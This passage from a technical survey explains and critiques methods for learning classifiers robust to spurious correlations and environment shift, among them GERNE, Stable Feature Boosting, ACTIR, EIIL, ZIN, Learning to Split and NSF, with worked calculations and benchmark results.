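In the example, $c=\tfrac12$. When $c(\beta+1)=1$, all values are equally common, and GERNE is equivalent on average to resampling, which draws the same number of examples from each group. Larger values of $\beta$ make the rare groups more common than the others. Extrapolation also makes the gradients noisier, which Asaad and colleagues think may help the network find solutions that work better on new data. But too much noise is harmful. In one experiment on coloured digits, training became unstable at $\beta=1.2$ and diverged above 1.22, where the equivalent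 shares would fall outside 0 to 1.

### What extrapolation adds to resampling

Making GERNE's two batches requires knowing which examples have the spurious feature. If there are no labels for it, GERNE first trains a biased classifier. Then, within each class, it puts the examples whose correct class the classifier gives the lowest probability into a separate group. This works only as well as the biased classifier separates the rare examples from the rest. Methods that sort examples by a classifier's mistakes have the same limitation.

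The table gives GERNE's worst-group accuracy, with the best of the other methods in brackets. In CivilComments, the task is to recognize toxic language in online comments.

| Labels for the spurious feature | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training and validation data | 90.20% (91.00%) | 91.98% (90.40%) | 74.65% (73.70%) |
| In validation data only | 90.21% (89.00%) | 86.28% (88.80%) | 71.00% (69.90%) |
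| In neither | 89.88% (89.00%) | 74.24% (74.10%) | 63.10% (68.60%) |

GERNE led in six of the nine comparisons, usually by about a point. On CelebA, its accuracy fell by 12 points when the validation data had no gender labels. Asaad and colleagues attribute the drop to having to choose settings by the accuracy of the worst class, which favours the common groups within that class. On Waterbirds, the validation data are balanced within each class, so choosing settings this way did little harm.

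Comparing GERNE with resampling isolates the benefit of extrapolation. With known labels, extrapolation raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.8 points in eight tests on coloured digits and on photographs with added visual noise. Accuracy rose much more on bFFHQ, from 69.8% to 77.1%, where the task is to tell young faces from old ones and gender is the spurious feature. But the bFFHQ test measured accuracy only on the rare group, so giving this group extra weight could raise the score even if the common group did worse.

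Later in 2025, Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler applied GERNE to microscope images cut into small patches, in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images*. Patches with a tumour usually contained more tissue, so a network could use the amount of tissue as a shortcut. Under two definitions of a "large" tissue area, GERNE raised worst-group accuracy from 73.5% to 80.9% and from 69.5% to 76.4%, while accuracy averaged over the two classes fell by 1.4 and 4.3 points. They compared GERNE only with ERM, so resampling might have worked about as well. Zhao and colleagues included GERNE in their 2026 comparison, but they took results from the original papers where they could instead of rerunning the methods.

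Asaad and colleagues build both batches from one dataset, but two real environments could in principle replace them. In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label in 90% of cases in one environment and 80% in the other, so $\beta=3$ would cancel colour's influence on the first step. In the flipped version, shape agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one environment and 70% in the other, so $\beta=2$ would cancel shape and keep colour (own calculations). Unlike sorting by mistakes, comparing environments this way would distinguish the two versions without labels for colour or shape.

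GERNE would need a good value of $\beta$, though, which depends on correlations that the researcher doesn't know. Extrapolating would also amplify noise. If the two batches are independent and equally noisy, the variance of the combined gradient is $(1+\beta)^2+\beta^2$ times that of a single batch, or 25 times at $\beta=3$ (own calculation). The more alike the environments are, the further GERNE would have to extrapolate and the larger the batches it would need.

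## Using unstable features in an unseen environment

Most of the methods so far try to stop a classifier from using the unstable feature, which can waste information. In the usual test environment of Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, so a classifier that predicted the opposite label to the one colour indicates would be right 90% of the time, compared with 75% for one that uses only shape. However, using colour this way requires knowing how it relates to the label in the new environment.

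Labelled images from the new environment would show how colour relates to the label there, but *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) shows that unlabelled images can be enough. Its method, Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), predicts labels from the stable feature, shape, and compares these predictions with colour. The predictions are often wrong, but they are as reliable in the new environment as in the old ones, so the comparison shows how colour now relates to the label.

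### A stable predictor as teacher

SFB splits the output of one network into a stable and an unstable part. The training loss has four terms:

- the loss of a stable predictor, which uses only the stable part and is the same in every environment;
- the loss of that predictor combined with a classifier on the unstable part, which has its own weights in each environment;
- a penalty for instability in the stable predictor, such as the one used in IRM;
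- a penalty if the two parts are still related among examples with the same label.

Eastwood and colleagues then calibrate the stable predictor, so that about 75% of the images to which it gives a 75% chance of class 1 really belong to class 1. In the new environment, the method takes four steps:

1. Run the stable predictor on the unlabelled images and treat its predictions as labels. These are called pseudo-labels.
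2. Train a new classifier to predict the pseudo-labels from the unstable features alone.
3. Correct the new classifier's probabilities for the errors in the pseudo-labels.
4. Combine the corrected probabilities with those of the stable predictor.

The classifier in step 2 must not use the stable features as input. Otherwise, it could reproduce every pseudo-label by copying the stable predictor and would learn nothing about colour.

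### Correcting for wrong pseudo-labels

Let $Y$ be the true label (0 or 1), $\hat Y$ the pseudo-label, $S$ the stable features and $U$ the unstable ones. The accuracy of the pseudo-labels on each class is

$$\epsilon_1=\Pr[\hat Y=1\mid Y=1],\qquad \epsilon_0=\Pr[\hat Y=0\mid Y=0]$$

Among images with a given colour, the pseudo-label is 1 for a share $\epsilon_1$ of those in class 1 and, by mistake, for a share $1-\epsilon_0$ of those in class 0. This assumes that the stable predictor is equally accurate on every colour within a class. Then

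$$\Pr[\hat Y=1\mid U]=\epsilon_1\Pr[Y=1\mid U]+(1-\epsilon_0)\big(1-\Pr[Y=1\mid U]\big)$$

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

$$\Pr[Y=1\mid U]=\frac{\Pr[\hat Y=1\mid U]+\epsilon_0-1}{\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1}$$

Suppose the stable predictor is 75% accurate on both classes and assigns 30% of the red test images to class 1. The true share of class 1 among red images is then $(0.30+0.75-1)/0.50=10\%$. Counting 1,000 red images confirms this (own calculation):

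| True class | Red images | Assigned to class 1 | Assigned to class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Class 0 | 900 | 225 | 675 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |

The correction needs $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$, which seem to require true labels. But a calibrated predictor's own probabilities reveal how often it is wrong. Eastwood and colleagues use these probabilities as the pseudo-labels, so an image with a 75% chance of class 1 counts as three quarters of a class 1 image. With $p$ for the predicted probability of class 1, the accuracies are

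$$\epsilon_1=\frac{\mathbb E[p^2]}{\mathbb E[p]},\qquad \epsilon_0=\frac{\mathbb E[(1-p)^2]}{\mathbb E[1-p]}$$

In the example, $p$ is 0.75 for half of the test images and 0.25 for the other half. Both accuracies are then 62.5%, and red images have an average pseudo-label of 0.40 instead of 0.30. The correction still gives $(0.40+0.625-1)/0.25=10\%$ (own calculation).

### Adding the log-odds

The odds of class 1 are its probability divided by that of class 0. If the stable and unstable features are independent given the label, Bayes' rule splits the odds into separate factors:

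$$\frac{\Pr[Y=1\mid S,U]}{\Pr[Y=0\mid S,U]}=\frac{\Pr[S\mid Y=1]}{\Pr[S\mid Y=0]}\cdot\frac{\Pr[U\mid Y=1]}{\Pr[U\mid Y=0]}\cdot\frac{\Pr[Y=1]}{\Pr[Y=0]}$$

Applying Bayes' rule again to each of the first two factors, and taking logarithms, gives the rule for combining the predictions. With $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for the log-odds,

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr[Y=1\mid S,U]=\operatorname{logit}\Pr[Y=1\mid S]+\operatorname{logit}\Pr[Y=1\mid U]-\operatorname{logit}\Pr[Y=1]$$

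The last term is needed because both predictions already account for how common class 1 is. It is zero when the classes are equally common.

Consider a red image that the stable predictor assigns to class 1. Its shape gives odds of 3 to 1 for class 1, and its colour gives odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these gives odds of 1 to 3, or a 25% chance of class 1. The table above gives the same figure, since 75 of the 300 red images assigned to class 1 are actually in that class.

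Without the correction, the classifier would use 30% instead of 10% for red images, and the combined chance would be 56%. It would then follow shape whenever shape and colour disagreed, and its accuracy would stay at 75%. With the correction, it follows colour in those cases and reaches 90% (own calculations).

### What the method needs

Eastwood and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the combined classifier approaches the best possible one as the number of unlabelled test images grows. The stable predictor only has to be better than chance, which means that $\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1$ must exceed 1.

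However, a weak teacher needs far more data because the correction divides by $\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1$, which shrinks as the teacher becomes less accurate. With 75% accuracy on both classes and 100 red images, the estimate of 10% would typically be off by about 9 points. With 55% accuracy it would be off by about 50 points, and reducing that error to 9 points would take about 30 times as many images (own calculation).

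The stable predictor's probabilities must also remain correct in the new environment, but they can become wrong if the class frequencies change. Suppose a pneumonia detector is 75% accurate on both sick and healthy patients, and half the patients in the training hospitals were sick. A positive result then means a 75% chance of pneumonia. In a hospital where only 20% of patients are sick, the same result means a 43% chance (own calculation), so the pseudo-labels and the correction would both be wrong.

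The most demanding condition is that the stable and unstable features are independent given the label. Eastwood and colleagues show with a small example that the problem can be unsolvable without it. Suppose shape and colour are independent, each with two equally common values. The label is 1 only for round red objects in one environment and only for round green objects in another, and 0 for everything else. In both environments, half of the round objects and none of the others have label 1. The unlabelled images also look the same in both, so the method has no way to tell whether red or green indicates label 1. SFB would give both colours a 25% chance of label 1, when the true figures are 50% for one and 0% for the other (own calculation).

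Dependence can also make the method reverse a feature's meaning. Suppose both classes and both colours are equally common, and 40% of red images belong to class 1. The stable predictor is 75% accurate on class 1 for both colours. It is also 75% accurate on class 0 overall, but 90% accurate for green images and only 65% for red ones, perhaps because red digits are harder to read. It then assigns 51% of red images to class 1, and the correction raises this to 52% (own calculation), so the method treats red as weak evidence for class 1 when it is actually evidence against it.

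A teacher that uses colour breaks the condition more severely, because its pseudo-labels reflect how colour related to the label in training. Eastwood and colleagues retrained an ERM classifier on its own pseudo-labels, without correction, in an environment where colour agreed with the label 10% of the time. Its accuracy fell from 16.4% to 9.9%. The method therefore depends on finding stable features first, and Eastwood and colleagues call the need for a stable and calibrated predictor perhaps its greatest practical challenge.

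### Experiments with colours, sketches and tissue

In 2023, Eastwood and colleagues tested SFB on two synthetic datasets and on Colored MNIST. In all three, the stable feature alone gives 75% accuracy, and the best possible use of both features gives about 90% in the test environment. In the second synthetic dataset, the stable feature directly affects the unstable one, so the two are not independent given the label.

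| Test accuracy | Synthetic, independent | Synthetic, dependent | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.9% | 11.6% | 27.9% |
| IRM | 74.9% | 69.6% | 69.7% |
| SFB's stable predictor alone | 74.7% | 74.9% | 70.6% |
| SFB after adapting to unlabelled test data | 89.2% | 88.6% | 88.1% |

On Colored MNIST, an oracle trained on labelled test data reached 89.9% accuracy. The researchers chose the training settings that gave the best accuracy in the test environment, as is common with this dataset, so the scores of SFB and IRM are probably somewhat too high.

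SFB's success on dependent data is surprising, and Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the independence condition may be stricter than necessary. But the network may have learned to use whether the two features match. Given the label, whether they match is independent of the stable feature, and it is enough to reach 90% accuracy in the test environment (own calculation). A network that learned this combination would satisfy the independence condition, so the experiment may not show that SFB tolerates dependence.

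On Colored MNIST, adapting without the correction reached 78.0% accuracy. Adding the correction raised this to 83.4%, and also calibrating the stable predictor raised it to 84.9%. Further rounds, which the theorem does not cover, used new pseudo-labels from the combined classifier and raised accuracy to 88.7%, close to the 89.0% that SFB reached when it adapted with true labels.

The researchers also varied how often colour agreed with the label in the test environment. SFB's accuracy was 99% to 100% when colour always agreed or always disagreed. When colour was uninformative, SFB reached 69.2%, about the same as IRM's 69.9%, so trying to use colour barely reduced accuracy. Retraining the whole IRM network on its own pseudo-labels also worked well when colour was informative, but accuracy fell to 63.5% when colour was uninformative.

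The gains were smaller on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. The researchers trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Adapting raised SFB's accuracy by 2 to 3 points on every style, leaving it 1 to 6 points above ERM. No one knows whether the independence condition holds for these images.

On Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from five hospitals, SFB scored about the same as ERM and IRM, with 90.3% against 90.2% for both. Since IRM enforces stability but did no better than ERM in a new hospital, training probably did not isolate an unstable feature whose relationship to the label SFB could relearn.

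### Ten labelled examples

A few labels from the new environment can replace the pseudo-labels. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (Jiang and Veitch, 2022) introduces ACTIR, a method for tasks in which the label causes the features, as a disease causes the shadows on an X-ray. Jiang and Veitch assume that a hidden factor influences both the label and some of the features, and that only the distribution of this factor differs between environments. The features that this factor does not influence then keep a stable relation to the label.

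The classifier for environment $e$ outputs the log-odds

$$f^e(x)=g(x)+M^e h(x)$$

where $g$ is a stable predictor, $h$ represents the unstable features, and the weights $M^e$ determine what those features mean in that environment. During training, ACTIR penalizes a simple measure of dependence between the two parts given the label. SFB later used the same penalty. In a new environment, only a linear layer has to be retrained, which takes few examples.

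With ten labelled test examples, ACTIR's accuracy rose from 74.8% to 89.3% on the independent synthetic data, and from 70.3% to 85.3% on a version of Colored MNIST. IRM gained nothing from the same ten examples, presumably because its representation no longer contained colour. SFB reached the same accuracy on the synthetic data using unlabelled test examples, but it needed many more of them.

Ten labels are enough here because colour is so informative. If colour agrees with the label 10% of the time, the chance that it agrees in five or more of ten examples is 0.2%. If it agreed 40% of the time, the chance that it agreed in six or more would be one in six, and the ten labels would then suggest the opposite of the true correlation (own calculations).

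ACTIR relies on the assumption that the label causes the features. In the dependent synthetic data, the stable feature causes the label instead, and Eastwood and colleagues found that ACTIR's stable predictor was only 43.5% accurate there, well below IRM. ACTIR also did worse than ERM on the sketches in PACS. Jiang and Veitch suspect that the three training styles, all in colour, were not diverse enough to separate stable from unstable features.

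ACTIR's lead over ERM on Camelyon17 was probably due to training settings. Jiang and Veitch reported 77.7% for ACTIR and 70.8% for ERM. Eastwood and colleagues raised ERM to about 90% by lowering the learning rate and stopping earlier. No one has shown that ACTIR would still be ahead with comparable tuning.

### Choosing features from the new environment's inputs

SFB and ACTIR both need stable features. Sometimes there are none, because an important cause of the outcome is missing from the data. A laboratory measurement may stand in for a patient's unrecorded physiological state, for example, but a hospital that changes how it takes the measurement weakens that link. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, propose deciding in each environment whether to use such a substitute, or proxy. Their method (EACS) looks only at the unlabelled inputs:

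1. Fit one predictor for each candidate set of features, using the pooled training data.
2. In each training environment, measure every predictor's error and summarize the inputs, for instance by their variances and correlations.
3. Train a selector that uses the summary to pick the set with the lowest error.
4. In a new environment, compute the same summary and use the set that the selector picks.

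Their main example has an outcome $Y=C_1+C_2+\text{noise}$ and a proxy $X=C_1-C_2+\text{noise}$, where $C_1$ is unrecorded. $C_1$, $C_2$ and the two noise terms each have variance 1. The table gives the mean squared error of two predictors fitted under these conditions (own calculation).

| New environment | Using $C_2$ only | Using $C_2$ and the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 2 | 1.5 |
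| Extra noise of variance 4 in the proxy | 2 | 2.5 |
| Extra variation of 4 in the unrecorded cause | 6 | 2.5 |

Noise in the proxy makes it worth dropping and also increases its variance, which a selector can detect without labels. But the last two rows have exactly the same distribution of inputs, even though the proxy is harmful in one and very useful in the other. As Zuo and Wang point out, no rule based on unlabelled inputs can choose correctly in both. Someone has to know which kind of change is plausible. The selector also cannot learn when to drop a proxy that was reliable in every training environment.

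Zuo and Wang tested EACS on the bicycle-sharing data, treating each of 730 days as an environment and predicting rentals from four weather measurements. Its mean squared error was 33.78, compared with 35.08 for ordinary least squares on all four measurements. The worst error, 47.44, came from a method that keeps only features with a stable relation to the outcome. It found none, so it predicted the average.

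The best result, 30.37, came from a more flexible model that adjusts the weight of every feature based on the day's summary. This flexibility can cause large errors when a new environment is unlike the training environments. In a second test, predicting income across US states, EACS and the flexible model were both less than 1% better than least squares when they learned their own summaries. With a fixed summary, the flexible model's error in Alaska was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for EACS and 0.78 for least squares. EACS can only choose or average predictors fitted on the pooled data, so it is less likely to make such large errors.

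### Modelling the environment instead of removing it

When hospitals apply different diagnostic criteria, even a perfect reading of the X-ray leaves some variation in the labels unexplained. Slavutsky and Blei include this variation in the model. For a yes-or-no label, they write the log-odds in environment $e$ as

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr[y=1\mid x,e]=\beta^\top f(x)+\gamma_e,\qquad \gamma_e\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

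A neural network $f$ represents what all environments share, and the random intercept $\gamma_e$ raises or lowers every prediction in environment $e$. A hospital that diagnoses pneumonia readily has a high intercept. Training estimates $\beta$, $f$ and $\sigma$ together, and the prediction for a new hospital averages over the intercepts that hospital might have. If the shared part gives log-odds of 2 and $\sigma$ is 1, the average probability is 84%, compared with 88% for a hospital with an intercept of zero (own calculation).

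Averaging makes the predictions less confident, but it never changes which of two labels is more likely. Any gain in accuracy must come from training, where the intercepts account for differences between hospitals that the network might otherwise fit using image features. Unlike SFB and EACS, the method does not adapt to the new environment, so it can make predictions for the first patient.

In simulations where environments differed only by such a shift, the model was close to optimal. It was less accurate when the environment also changed the effect of a feature, but still better than ERM and IRM. In a new version of Colored MNIST, the effect of colour on the label varied in strength during training and reversed in some test environments. A single intercept cannot represent that reversal, but the model still came closest to the best possible accuracy in every test environment.

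The evidence from real data is harder to interpret. The model had the highest accuracy on four tasks that involved predicting whether a molecule is active in a laboratory test, with molecules grouped by their core structure. On two of these tasks, its accuracy was identical to three decimal places in every run, as it would be if the model gave every molecule the more common label. If that is what happened, then on the task where it scored 86.6%, predicting the same probability for every molecule would have given a slightly better Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) than the model's, 0.116 compared with 0.120 (own calculation). The model also did best on Camelyon17, but every method used a small network, and the comparison left out the pretrained network with which Eastwood and colleagues reached 90% using ERM.

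Another method gives the classifier information about the environment as an extra input, and it needs no batch of test data. In *What's in a Latent?*, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) cluster images using features from an image generator, which mainly capture style. They then add a description of the nearest cluster to each image's ordinary features. Across five datasets, this raised accuracy on unseen environments by an average of 2.6 points over ERM. They chose the number of clusters using test accuracy, so the real gain may be smaller.

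### When to discard the feature

SFB and EACS need a batch of inputs from the new environment before they can adapt. A hospital that installs a pneumonia detector may collect enough X-rays within weeks, but the detector has to work for the patients who arrive in the meantime. Until the hospital has enough X-rays, a stable predictor is the safer choice.

The environment must also stay the same for long enough. Suppose a classifier has learned that colour predicts the correct label only 10% of the time, so it reverses colour's prediction and reaches 90% accuracy. If colour then returns to being right 90% of the time, the classifier's accuracy drops to 10%, while a classifier that uses only shape stays at 75%. Using colour gives higher average accuracy only if the adapted classifier is out of date in this way less than about 19% of the time (own calculation). Without labels, the change may go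 unnoticed, so it makes sense to label a few examples regularly even when the method does not need them.

Some features should not be used even if they improve accuracy. If a lender must not use gender, this holds even when gender predicts repayment in a new city and a method can learn how. SFB would make the problem worse, because it relies on gender more heavily the more predictive gender is there. It also does not identify which features its unstable part uses, so gender could affect the decision without anyone choosing to include it. The lender should instead train the classifier not to rely on gender, for example with group DRO over clusters, and accept any loss of accuracy.

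## When environment labels are missing

Many datasets come without environment labels. A hospital may have removed department names from its X-rays to protect privacy, or nobody may have recorded where a set of photographs came from. Several methods try to divide such pooled data into environments automatically. Pooled data alone cannot show whether colour or shape is the spurious feature in Colored MNIST, so each method must make an assumption or use extra information.

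### Searching for the split that most violates invariance

In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel infer the environments from the weaknesses of an ordinary classifier. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier $\tilde\Phi$ on the pooled data by ERM, then freeze it.
2. Give each example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, and adjust these probabilities to make the IRM penalty of the frozen classifier as large as possible.
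3. Train a new classifier on the inferred environments, with IRM or group DRO.

With $N$ for the number of examples and $w$ for a number that scales the classifier's output, the second step solves

$$\max_q\;\sum_e\Big\lVert\nabla_w\,\frac1N\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\,\tilde\Phi(x_i),y_i\big)\Big\rVert_{w=1}$$

The gradient shows whether the classifier would do better in environment $e$ if it were more confident or less confident. It is large when the classifier's confidence is badly wrong for that environment.

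Suppose the classifier has learned only colour in the pooled Colored MNIST data, where colour agrees with the label 85% of the time. It then assigns a probability of 85% to the label that matches the colour. The table compares three ways of splitting 1,000 images (own calculation).

| Split | Colour agrees with the label | Shape agrees with the label | Gradient in each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random halves | 85% and 85% | 75% and 75% | 0 |
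| The original environments | 80% and 90% | 75% and 75% | 0.04 |
| 850 images where colour agrees, 150 where it does not | 100% and 0% | 75% and 75% | 0.22 |

EIIL chooses the last split, on which IRM can easily distinguish the unstable colour from the stable shape. Creager and colleagues also measure how much the probability of a label given the colour differs between environments. The difference is 0.1 for the original environments and 1, the maximum, for the inferred ones.

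With two labels and a single output, the best split always separates the examples the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong (own calculation). EIIL therefore resembles Predict then Interpolate, but it tests the classifier on its own training data, where an overfitted network makes few mistakes. On Waterbirds, EIIL worked better when the first classifier had trained for only one epoch.

| Accuracy in EIIL's experiments | ERM | EIIL | With known environments or groups |
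|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test environment | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% (IRM) |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% (group DRO) |
| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% (group DRO) |

EIIL's gain on CivilComments came from what amounted to group DRO over the two labels, not from finding a spurious feature. Creager and colleagues chose the first classifier by the final model's worst-group accuracy on validation data, and the chosen classifier gave every comment the same label. Its mistakes were therefore all the comments with the other label, so EIIL grouped the comments by label.

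### When the first classifier learns the stable feature

EIIL needs a first classifier that relies on the spurious feature more than on the stable one. Creager and colleagues tested this by varying the share of labels they flipped in Colored MNIST. When they flipped more than 20%, shape was a poor predictor, so the first classifier learned colour, and EIIL did at least as well as IRM trained on the original environments. When they flipped 10% to 20%, EIIL did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM did well and EIIL failed.

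The reason is the same as for Predict then Interpolate. With 5% of the labels flipped, the first classifier follows shape, so its mistakes are the mislabelled images. This makes shape look unstable, while colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in both parts. IRM then discards shape and keeps colour (own calculation). When Creager and colleagues instead supplied a first classifier programmed to use only colour, EIIL did well at every noise level.

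A mixture of features can also weaken the split, which may be why EIIL's groups on CelebA differed by only 2 percentage points in their share of the more common gender. Creager and colleagues suggest checking the assumption by using validation data with the kind of shift expected later and picking a first classifier whose accuracy drops sharply on it, although a researcher with such data already has a second environment.

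### Why a better search cannot solve the problem

EIIL's failure on the flipped version of Colored MNIST, where it reached 17.8%, is an instance of a general limit. The proof by Lin and colleagues works by reversing the order in which the data arise. In the original process, shape determines the label, apart from noise, and the label then determines the colour. The same pooled data could arise as follows:

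1. Draw a colour at random.
2. Draw a label that agrees with the colour 85% of the time.
3. Draw a shape with the frequencies that the pooled data show for that colour and label.

Colour now acts as the stable feature. Any joint distribution can be factored this way, so the argument also covers photographs and text. If there are several stable features, the proof swaps one of them for the spurious ones.

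An unrestricted search for environments can make any imperfect predictor look unstable. For example, splitting Colored MNIST by whether shape agrees with the label makes shape look as unstable as colour does in EIIL's split. EIIL avoids this only by holding its first classifier fixed, so the choice of that classifier determines which feature looks unstable.

### Using time, place or other side information

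Lin and colleagues restrict the search instead. Their method, ZIN, assigns examples to environments using only auxiliary information $Z$, such as the date or location of a photograph. A function $\rho(Z)$ gives each example a share in each of $K$ environments. With $\Phi$ for the representation, $\omega$ for the shared classifier, $\omega_k$ for a separate classifier fitted to environment $k$, $R$ for the average loss and $R_k$ for its part from environment $k$, ZIN solves

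$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\;\max_{\rho,\{\omega_k\}}\;R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^K\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi)-R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big]$$

The bracket measures how much a separate classifier improves on the shared one. If the representation contains only stable features, separate classifiers have no advantage. The method searches for the division that gives them the largest advantage, while training the representation to remove that advantage.

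The auxiliary information has to meet two conditions:

- Once the stable features are known, no division based on $Z$ says anything more about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some division based on $Z$ changes its relation to the label.

Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are enough for ZIN to select exactly the stable features, given a flexible enough classifier and some further assumptions. If either condition fails, ZIN can prefer the wrong features. In Colored MNIST, a record of each image's environment would meet both conditions, because it reduces uncertainty about the label by 0.014 bits when colour is known and by nothing when shape is known (own calculation).

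Neither the label nor any direct cause or effect of it can serve as $Z$. In photographs of cows and camels, the date may be suitable if the herds move between pastures with the seasons. A keeper's note about the animal's milk would be unsuitable because it reveals the label directly. Lin and colleagues also show that dividing the data by giving each example its own free weight, as EIIL does, violates the first condition.

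In a simulation, the spurious feature agreed with the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of a period and 70% in the second, while the stable feature agreed 90% of the time in both halves. Given only the time of each example, ZIN reached 85.4% accuracy in its worst test environment, compared with 85.5% for IRM with the true environments, 57.3% for ERM and 16.8% for EIIL. In a test on satellite data, models trained on other continents classified land cover in Africa. ZIN reached 66.1% with location as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate, compared with 64.8% for EIIL and 58.3% for ERM. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score with climate to the fact that climate is directly relevant to land cover, which violates the first condition.

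Another experiment trained classifiers to recognize smiling in CelebA, on data in which smiling correlated with gender. Worst-case accuracy was 47.6% for ERM, 63.5% for ZIN with four other facial attributes as $Z$, 67.3% for ZIN with seven, and 75.0% for IRM, which received the gender labels. One of the seven attributes was high cheekbones. Smiling lifts the cheeks, so this attribute may be an effect of the label. If so, ZIN improved accuracy even though one of its conditions was violated.

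Nobody can test the first condition directly without knowing the stable features, so justifying it requires knowledge of how the data arose. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) proposes a partial check for constructed environments. It requires at least one feature to carry a minimum of 0.05 nats of information about the environment, and it tests whether the link between environment and label runs through the inputs. The original environments of Colored MNIST would fail the first requirement, because each colour and each shape is equally common in both (own calculation). The second test cannot show whether the link runs through stable features or spurious ones.

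The condition on spurious features requires diverse environments, even when the environments are given. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), recovery is statistically impossible when the environments are not diverse enough.

### Learning to Split

*Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (Bao and Barzilay, 2022) looks for a division of the data on which a classifier fails to generalize. It trains two networks against each other. The Splitter assigns each example to a training part or a testing part, based on its input and label. The Predictor trains from scratch on the training part and predicts the labels in the testing part. The Splitter then learns to move correctly predicted examples out of the testing part, and the cycle repeats, usually for fewer than 50 rounds.

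Some splits are hard for uninteresting reasons, such as a training part that is tiny or contains only one label. Bao and Barzilay therefore penalize the Splitter if the training part is far from 75% of the data or if the label frequencies differ between the parts. They also hold out a third of the training part to stop the Predictor from memorizing it.

On MultiNLI, the Predictor's accuracy fell from 79.4% on a random split to 27.8% on the split learned by the Splitter. Most sentence pairs with negation words were contradictions in the training part, but most were not in the testing part. The Splitter found this known spurious feature without annotations for it. Bao and Barzilay then divided each part by label and used the resulting subsets as groups for group DRO.

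| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no group labels | 64.8% | 41.1% | 60.4% |
| EIIL, no group labels | 64.5% | 41.7% | 64.7% |
| Learning to Split, no group labels | 86.1% | 83.3% | 72.1% |
| EIIL, group labels in validation data | 78.7% | 77.8% | 70.0% |
| Group DRO with predicted groups, group labels in validation data | 88.2% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

EIIL lost most of its advantage over ERM when it could not use group labels to choose its settings. The last row is a simple baseline that earlier work had overlooked. It trains a classifier on the labelled validation data to recognize the spurious feature, then uses the classifier's predictions to form groups in the training data. This baseline beat every method that used the same labels only for choosing settings. A researcher who can label the spurious feature in about a thousand images may therefore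 not need to infer environments.

The Waterbirds result probably overstates what Learning to Split can do with biased data alone, because the Splitter also learned from the validation images, which show each kind of bird equally often on land and water. The validation set contains roughly 600 birds on a background unusual for their kind, compared with 240 in the training set (own calculation).

Learning to Split assumes that the hardest split exposes a spurious feature, but it may expose wrong labels instead. When Bao and Barzilay gave 10% or 20% of ordinary MNIST digits random wrong labels, the Splitter put more than 99% of the mislabelled digits in the testing part. In Colored MNIST, the shape doesn't match the label in 25% of the images. Putting those images in the testing part meets the size constraint and gives a Predictor that follows shape 0% accuracy there. A split of the same size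 by colour leaves a Predictor that follows colour with 40% accuracy, because only 15% of the images have the unusual colour (own calculation). So the best split by the method's own standard makes shape, the stable feature, look spurious. In practice the search starts from a random split, on which the Predictor follows colour, so it may settle on a split by colour.

A person can check the result by looking at the testing part. If it contains polar bears on grass, the problem is probably the background, and if it contains many wrongly labelled bears, the problem is probably annotation errors. The method cannot help if the dataset has no polar bears on grass.

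### Assuming that the spurious feature is the stronger one

In *Let Samples Speak* (2025), Li, Liu and colleagues assume that a spurious feature does harm only when the network represents it more strongly than the stable feature. Their theory describes each example, with a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, as

$$x=[Ba,\;y,\;\delta]$$

The spurious feature $a$ is also $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the label with probability $\rho$. The number $B$ is its strength relative to the stable feature, and $\delta$ is noise. The centre of class $y$ lies at $[(2\rho-1)By,\,y,\,0]$. An example whose spurious feature disagrees with its label is closer to the centre of the wrong class exactly when

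$$(2\rho-1)B^2>1$$

If the spurious feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, $B$ must exceed about 1.05. At 60% agreement, it must exceed 2.24 (own calculations). When this condition holds, comparing distances to the class centres separates the two values of the spurious feature within each class.

The method, NSF, averages the two groups' centres with equal weight, which cancels the spurious feature. It then learns to rescale each feature of the frozen network so that examples move towards these neutral centres, and trains a new classifier on the rescaled features. This takes seconds once the network has been trained.

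| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | NSF | Group DRO with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 91.1% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 84.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 68.1% | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.1% | 79.5% | 69.9% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 31.2% | 70.2% | 74.5% |

Without using group labels, NSF came close to group DRO on most of these datasets and beat it on CivilComments. However, Li and colleagues learned the rescaling from validation data. The Waterbirds validation data are balanced, which gives NSF the same advantage that Learning to Split had.

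They also swapped the two attributes in CelebA, making gender the label and hair colour the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 92.4%, while average accuracy fell from 98.6% to 95.8%. NSF does not always remove the same attribute, because the network learns different features for each task. But if colour is both stable and stronger, as it could be in the flipped version of Colored MNIST, NSF will treat images with the unusual colour as the minority and remove colour.

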